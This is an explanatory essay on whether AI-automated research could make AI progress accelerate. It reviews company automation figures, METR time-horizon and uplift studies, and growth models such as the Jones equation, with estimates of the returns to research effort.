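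Those data come from an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, in which OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a month later, agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

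An AI classifier judged whether these tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them is reasonable, but it leaves out much of what makes research difficult, such as ideas whose value becomes clear only later.

OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the human staff worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. These figures measure input. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent's running time counts towards the total whether or not it solves the problem.

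The decline of OpenAI's internal help desks is more persuasive evidence, though anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Agents seem to be giving researchers real help with a tedious part of their job. But high-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people continue to set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

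### Time horizons

METR's time horizons can be used to compare AI models from different companies and over several years. METR collects software and research tasks and times skilled people doing them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person three hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

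According to Tadepalli's (2026) summary of METR's data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the earlier doubling time at seven months and the current one at about four, starting from tasks of roughly four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises annual growth from a little more than threefold to eightfold. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

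A success rate of 50% is far too low for a system that works alone. If a project needed all ten of its tasks to succeed at that rate, the chance of finishing would be about one in a thousand. METR also reports horizons at 80% reliability, which are much shorter. METR's test tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, unlike most jobs in a laboratory, where a newcomer needs weeks to learn the existing code and what colleagues have already tried.

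The method also gets harder to use as models improve. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks in a collection, few are left to show where it fails, and timing people on tasks that last for weeks is slow and expensive. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The trend is good evidence that AI can handle much longer programming tasks than it could two years ago. It is weaker evidence about projects lasting months, because METR has no comparable measurements at that length.

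AI models look less capable when tested on ordinary work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though the six included the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Do people get more done?

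These figures don't measure productivity, which is how much more a person or company achieves with AI than without it. The easiest way to estimate productivity gains is to ask the people using AI. In a spring 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that a preview of the company's Mythos model raised their output about fourfold, according to the news site gentic.news. Anthropic believed the real number was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

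People are poor judges of how much AI research AI already does. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey was little evidence of the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and said its own research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

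The best-known example is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

AI has improved so much since then that the trial is no longer evidence of whether AI slows programmers down. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR did not trust the size of the estimate. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the experiment probably missed the largest gains. The original trial still shows that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed, which is a reason to discount the fourfold figure from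 Anthropic's staff, though nobody knows by how much.

AI-written code can pass automated tests and still not be good enough to accept. The tests check that a program does what it should in certain cases. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, fits with the rest of the program and will be easy to change later. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which found that maintainers would have turned down many AI-written changes that passed the tests of a standard benchmark.

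This objection applies less to Anthropic's 90%, because that figure counts code the company accepted. Anthropic also says that Claude's code is now as good as its human programmers' code. But as AI writes more code, people have less time to read each line, and companies increasingly use AI to review it too. Acceptance may therefore be a weaker guarantee of quality than it was when people wrote and reviewed everything.

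### Mathematics and other work with checkable answers

The most dramatic evidence of what AI can do in research comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Also on 6 October, it published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

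In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge says he guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got far ahead of him.

These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know, and that its abilities improved greatly within about a year. An AI that can produce a new construction in complexity theory could presumably produce new ideas in machine learning too.

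Mathematics has a great advantage over most research because a proof can be checked without waiting for anything to happen in the world. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and so did the main proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in one of its versions. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with computer-checkable proofs. Because checking is easy, a model can make millions of attempts during training and learn from those that succeed, and a company can later run the model on thousands of problems and keep only the answers that pass.

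OpenAI's model made progress on about one problem in eleven. That is an excellent result in mathematics, because the other ten attempts used little more than computing time. The same rate would be much less useful if each attempt produced a plausible plan for a new AI model that could only be tested with a three-month training run.

Some AI research resembles mathematics in that its results are easy to check. A researcher who wants faster code can run the old and new versions, check that they give the same output and compare the times. Other questions take longer to settle, such as whether a method that helps a small model will also help a large one. Some may have no clear test, such as whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has thought to try.

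Progress so far has followed this division. Epoch AI found signs that AI capabilities had begun to improve faster in three of the four measures it examined. All three focused on programming and mathematics, areas that companies had explicitly worked on and where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before companies introduced reasoning models.

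Judgement is harder to check, but there is some direct evidence about it. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step a model proposed with the one the researcher chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Chan and colleagues also mention AI that, in some situations, predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. Another system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

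So AI can exercise some research judgement, and it is improving. But choosing the next step in a session that a person has already set up is a smaller decision than choosing what to spend a year on, and a single workshop paper is a modest achievement by the standards of a leading laboratory. The same models also still fail at some practical work. GPT-6, for example, can't solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

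### Why 45 times the code gives twice the progress

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else, a project that took 100 days now takes 55, making it about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 days. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, saying that as AI takes over some tasks, the ones it does worst take up a larger share of researchers' time and limit the overall pace of research.

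Kwa, writing about Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, observed that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. In the example above, researchers could at most double their code, because they would finish at most twice as many projects and each would need the same amount of code as before. Eightfold and 45-fold increases are both well above that limit. Unless coding used to take up nearly all of their time, Anthropic's staff must now be writing far more code for each result. A reader of Kwa's post describes something similar in product development, where a team can test more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

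Extra code still has some value. A researcher may build a tool that previously wasn't worth the effort, or test ten variations of an idea instead of the two they once had time for. But the tenth variation is usually less useful than the first, so output rises much faster than research progress.

The most thorough attempt to measure progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

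The estimate is based partly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have understated their abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

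Unreleased models affected the result. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady trend with a single jump when Mythos appeared. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had not expected this, and had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Companies can make faster progress for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more chips or more staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the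 gain in the coding example and less than half of what Anthropic's staff had estimated for themselves, although a person's output is not the same as a company's progress.

Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. A confidential version of the report was slightly less reassuring. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it put the central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low,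 but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A doubling of the pace is a large effect for a technology to have on its own development, and a year earlier few people could have shown any effect. That is still far from the fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027*, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Most of the gain comes from AI helping human researchers. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic describe "signs of life".

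## How could automated research make AI progress accelerate?

AI progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. A single doubling of the pace of research makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Better AI speeds up research by adding to the workforce, but further improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first.

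Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory where progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before, so the second takes three. Two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would fit into eight months.

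Research gets harder in both versions. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The Jones equation

Most models of a software-driven intelligence explosion adapt an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

rate of improvement = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

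*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is how much *A* rises each month. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume less than that, because some researchers will try the same ideas or have to wait for one another. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for the value.

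β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate, or the proportional improvement each month:

growth rate = δ · L^λ / A^β

If staff is fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as *A* rises. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. A company can keep growth steady only by hiring fast enough for L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, it needs about 59% more researchers for each doubling of efficiency. This could explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

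The same condition explains *r*, the returns to research effort. When growth is steady, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as the staff, so each doubling of either goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. That makes *r* equal to λ/β, or 1.5 in this example. This means economists can estimate *r* from data on human research, before AI takes over any of the work.

### Replacing people with AI

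Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of compute, *C*. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, the same chips can run twice as many. The number of researchers is therefore:

L = C · A

Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only *A* changes, since δ and *C* are fixed. If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with *A* and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows, and if the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially at a steady rate.

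In the hiring example, a company with human staff needed 59% more researchers per doubling of efficiency just to maintain its growth rate. A company with AI researchers gets the equivalent of 100% more researchers from each doubling, and the surplus speeds up the next one. I. J. Good in effect assumed that λ exceeds β when he argued that an intelligence explosion would occur.

Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly better AI raises research output. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency added only 0.5% to effective research effort, because people still did some of the work or researchers had to wait for chips to run experiments. The λ in the exponent would then fall from 0.6 to 0.3, below the β of 0.4. Progress would slow, with each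 doubling of efficiency taking about 7% longer than the last.

### Two worked cases

To see how much β matters, suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes eight months, about as long as training efficiency has been taking to double, according to one estimate that Davidson and Houlden cite. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

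If β is 0.4, that factor is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so successive doublings take 8, 7.0, 6.1 and 5.3 months, and so on. These times form a geometric series, whose sum is the first term divided by one minus the factor. Infinitely many doublings therefore take about 62 months in total.

If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before. Successive doublings take 8, 9.2, 10.6 and 12.1 months, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

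| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Months needed if β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | Months needed if β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 times | 31 | 54 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 46 | 161 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 58 | 807 |

A millionfold gain takes less than five years if β is 0.4 and 67 years if it is 0.8. But the second doubling takes seven months in the first case and nine in the second, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. It might take a year or two to tell the two cases apart.

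The accelerating case assumes that automation brings no immediate jump in speed, and without one, even that case takes nearly four years to deliver a thousandfold gain, too slow to count as a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden expect a large jump, because a company would suddenly have far more researchers. Their median estimate is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. At eight times the speed, the first doubling would take one month instead of eight, and the entire infinite series of doublings would take less than eight months.

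The slowing case would also be quick after such a jump, reaching a thousandfold gain in about 20 months. Eth and Davidson similarly calculate that with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. An *r* above 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for dramatic progress within a year, and the initial jump may matter as much as *r* does.

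How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so *r* alone doesn't determine that either. Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. That is slightly lower than in the accelerating case above, but each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last, compared with 87% in that case. They calculate that if the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

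A λ above 1 is surprising, though, because it implies that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they get in one another's way. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. Chan and colleagues' estimate therefore depends heavily on λ, which is hard to measure.

### Why nobody expects the infinity

In the accelerating case, *A* becomes infinite at month 62. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes *A* will actually become infinite.

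There are good reasons not to extrapolate this equation indefinitely. Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. Davidson and Houlden observe that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Speed is also limited, because signals take time to cross a chip and some problems have to be solved one after another. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations like this one on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, so the equation may not hold for an enormous automated workforce.

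The equation could still be useful. Exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria in a dish very well, even though the bacteria eventually run out of food. Ord argues that a curve with an asymptote could likewise fit AI progress over a wide range of abilities before it failed. In the accelerating case, the first 20 doublings produce a roughly millionfold gain in 58 months, and all further growth happens in the last four months. A limit somewhere above a millionfold gain would therefore barely affect the first four and a half years.

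A lower limit on how good software can get would matter much more. Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to their model by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* each time software becomes twice as good, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, *r* falls to 1 after a third of the doublings, when software is about 2,000 times as good as at the start. From then on, progress slows. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research system, but admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. They also assume how *r* falls, and say this assumption could be too aggressive or too conservative.

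### Faster than exponential, but without an asymptote

The asymptote is partly a result of the form of the equation. If the rate of improvement is a constant times some power of *A*, growth is either exponential, slower than exponential, or headed for an asymptote. In August 2026 Ord showed that this form leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

Ord calls that power *r*, which is easy to confuse with the *r* that stands for λ/β. His *r* is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. It is 1.2 in the accelerating case above, where λ/β is 1.5, and 0.8 in the slowing case, where λ/β is 0.75. Both versions of *r* equal 1 when λ equals β, but their other values can't be compared.

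In Ord's main example of a path between exponential growth and an asymptote, *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A* times the logarithm of *A*. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. With suitable starting values, *A* doubles once in the first eight months, twice in the next eight, then four times, then eight times. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* never becomes infinite because every eight-month period contains a finite number of doublings.

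This kind of growth could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as that number grew, by learning from the others. Ord concedes that a little duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily prevent this growth.

Growth can be fast enough to be a concern even without an asymptote. In this example, *A* would have doubled 31 times after 40 months, increasing about two billion-fold. In the accelerating case, which has an asymptote, it would have doubled only seven times by then.

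### How long one turn of the loop takes

Ord's second argument applies more widely. Someone has to design, build and deploy a better system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The equations above ignore this delay because they assume that every tiny improvement takes effect immediately.

He compares it to the howl of a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room each time, so the volume rises in steps. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. The steps in AI research vary far more in length. An AI might improve the software tools around it in seconds, but a better training method takes months to produce results, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

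If each generation of AI takes the same time to build, efficiency can't approach infinity at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations can be finished by any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a company builds a new AI every three months, and the first is twice as efficient as its predecessor, the second four times as efficient as the first, the third 16 times as efficient as the second, and the fourth 256 times as efficient as the third. Efficiency would rise more than 32,000-fold in a year, and the average doubling time within each generation would fall from three months to about eleven days. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would keep falling towards zero, but efficiency would still be finite on every future date.

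An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings within four years. There would be no asymptote if generation times shrank more slowly, to half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on after a first generation of one year, because their total would grow without limit.

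Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. How short they can get depends largely on the length of training runs. Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten these runs by using some of each efficiency gain to train faster. If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects progress to start at the exponential pace set by human researchers, then grow faster than exponentially as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress may settle into a much faster exponential pace before levelling off as AI approaches its limits.

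This makes the most extreme forecasts less plausible, but it is weak evidence against a fast takeoff, which requires only a large speed-up that lasts long enough. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, AI would still make a decade of progress every year.

It also makes an explosion harder to recognise from outside. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but outsiders couldn't tell from those figures whether it was heading for an asymptote or how far it would go. Ord suggests governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main stages of training.

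### More workers or better ones

The formula L = C · A measures labour by the number of workers. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, the company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is only as intelligent as before. Ord therefore says these models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful.

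Tadepalli is less comfortable treating researchers as interchangeable. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. Capability determines the share of tasks that AI can do, while efficiency determines how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

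In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone would produce a huge AI workforce held up by tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone would spread a fixed AI workforce over more and more tasks. The share of tasks left to people must shrink quickly enough, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

Tadepalli's condition makes an explosion harder to achieve than the simple model implies. But Chan and colleagues note that if, as the objection goes, many mediocre researchers can't replace a brilliant one, a more capable AI adds more to research than the simple model allows, so the feedback could be stronger and an explosion easier to achieve.

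Davidson and Houlden try to keep the simple equation by changing what *A* measures. They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This puts gains in intelligence and efficiency on one scale, but it requires speculative assumptions about how many extra copies a given gain in intelligence is worth.

It is similarly hard to translate a rise in *A* into a takeoff, because the equation doesn't specify the level of *A* at which AI becomes superintelligent. Davidson and Houlden rely on Ryan Greenblatt's rough guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute would take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking at 120 times human speed. With no new chips, the whole millionfold increase would have to come from better software.

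Ord is more cautious about what efficiency can achieve. He argues that on tasks where a computer can't check the answers, even unlimited compute might not make today's kinds of AI better than people.

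## Are the returns high enough for progress to accelerate itself?

If AI did all AI research, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research effort, *r*, were above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubled algorithmic efficiency. Most published estimates of *r* are too close to 1, and too uncertain, to rule out either an acceleration or a slowdown.

### Estimates of r

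When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, *r* is 12/8, or 1.5. Deciding what counts as research effort is harder than doing this calculation.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried two measures, one of which was the number of papers published in a field. They compared the growth in that number with existing estimates of how fast efficiency had improved, and got central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Their estimate for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, was about 1.2.

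Ho and Whitfill's other measure of research effort combined staff and computing power at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Staff doubled about every ten months and spending on compute about every six. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, so research effort doubled about every 7.2 months. They took efficiency to be doubling about every 7.6 months, which puts *r* at about 0.96. For language models, *r* is therefore below 1 on this measure of effort and above 1 on the other.

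Computer chess offers cleaner data, because a chess program's rating measures its strength at any time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. The paper compared Stockfish's efficiency gains with the number of tests its developers ran each day, and estimated *r* at 0.83.

Eth and Davidson estimated returns of 1 to 4 by comparing doubling times with the growth of research effort in several areas of software. Davidson and Houlden adjusted the historical evidence to account for shortages of compute and for AI becoming more intelligent. Their median estimate was 1.2, and they gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first, after the initial jump from automation.

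| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
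| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the only one whose whole range lies above 1. It is also the most relevant, since companies are using language models to automate research. But it relies on counting papers, which is a poor measure of effort because much of the work happens inside companies that don't publish it. The chess estimate uses better data, but improving one chess program may be very different from improving AI in general.

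### A tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated that AI progress would become ten times faster within 17 months of full automation. They used Ho and Whitfill's results, averaging λ (the effect of adding researchers) and β (how much harder ideas become to find) across the three fields. Efficiency would have to double about eight and a half times, a 360-fold gain, to reach the tenfold pace. AI would then make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

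The calculation assumes that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, that *r* stays the same throughout the 360-fold gain, and that neither compute nor data runs short. All three assumptions favour acceleration. But the calculation starts from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, when people still do much of the research, and a company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would probably start faster.

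The 17-month figure also depends on numbers that the original researchers don't trust. Ho and Whitfill say λ and β can't be estimated well separately, and call earlier estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

We can't detect that difference from a period of steady growth. If efficiency doubles 1.4 times each time research effort doubles, a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits the record exactly as well as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5. After full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before it in the first case and 87% as long in the second.

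Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress that the data are limited and the models simple. They also argue that an automated workforce could grow quickly. The price of reaching a given level of AI ability has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of cheaper hardware. They estimate that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of AI researchers by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

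### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

The estimates so far describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Tadepalli, whose model divides research into tasks, asks instead whether progress could accelerate while people still do some of them. That requires two things:

- **Efficiency:** each doubling of research effort must more than double the work AI can do, with the same compute, on tasks it has already taken over.
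- **Capability:** each doubling of research effort must also more than double the most research a company could do if it had unlimited AI labour but still needed people for the remaining tasks.

Tadepalli again estimates the efficiency returns by dividing growth rates. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. Each doubling of effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed for progress to accelerate itself.

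The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody publishes a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The share of work left to people then depends on how much of a researcher's time goes into tasks longer than the horizon. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The horizon has been doubling about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

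With these figures, each doubling of research effort cuts the share of work left to people by a factor of about 2.5. Because the rest of the research has to wait for that work, the maximum amount of research a company could do rises about elevenfold, or 3.45 doublings. The central estimate of the capability returns is therefore 3.45.

The estimate for capability returns appears comfortably high enough, but the evidence for it is weak. The calculation of how much work long tasks account for uses only the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while research projects can last for months. No one has measured how easily a company can make up for scarce human work with more AI work, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of the whole economy. The 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns, so either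 condition could fail.

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, only efficiency fell short; in 7%, only capability did; and in the remaining 7%, both did.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, given ranges of inputs that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Someone who trusted different studies would choose other ranges and get another percentage. The model also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It excludes full automation because it assumes that people always keep some share of the work, however small.

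The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust than the 49% figure. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurred, while the other five inputs together accounted for 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

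### How fast is efficiency improving?

Researchers' estimates of efficiency progress vary widely. Tadepalli averages four measurements, and Cunningham and colleagues report others, including an estimate of tenfold a year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The table shows the value of *r* that each estimate would imply if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes.

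| What the researchers measured | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Compute needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Cost of answering graduate-level science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
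| All methods used to build language models, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All methods used to build language models, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

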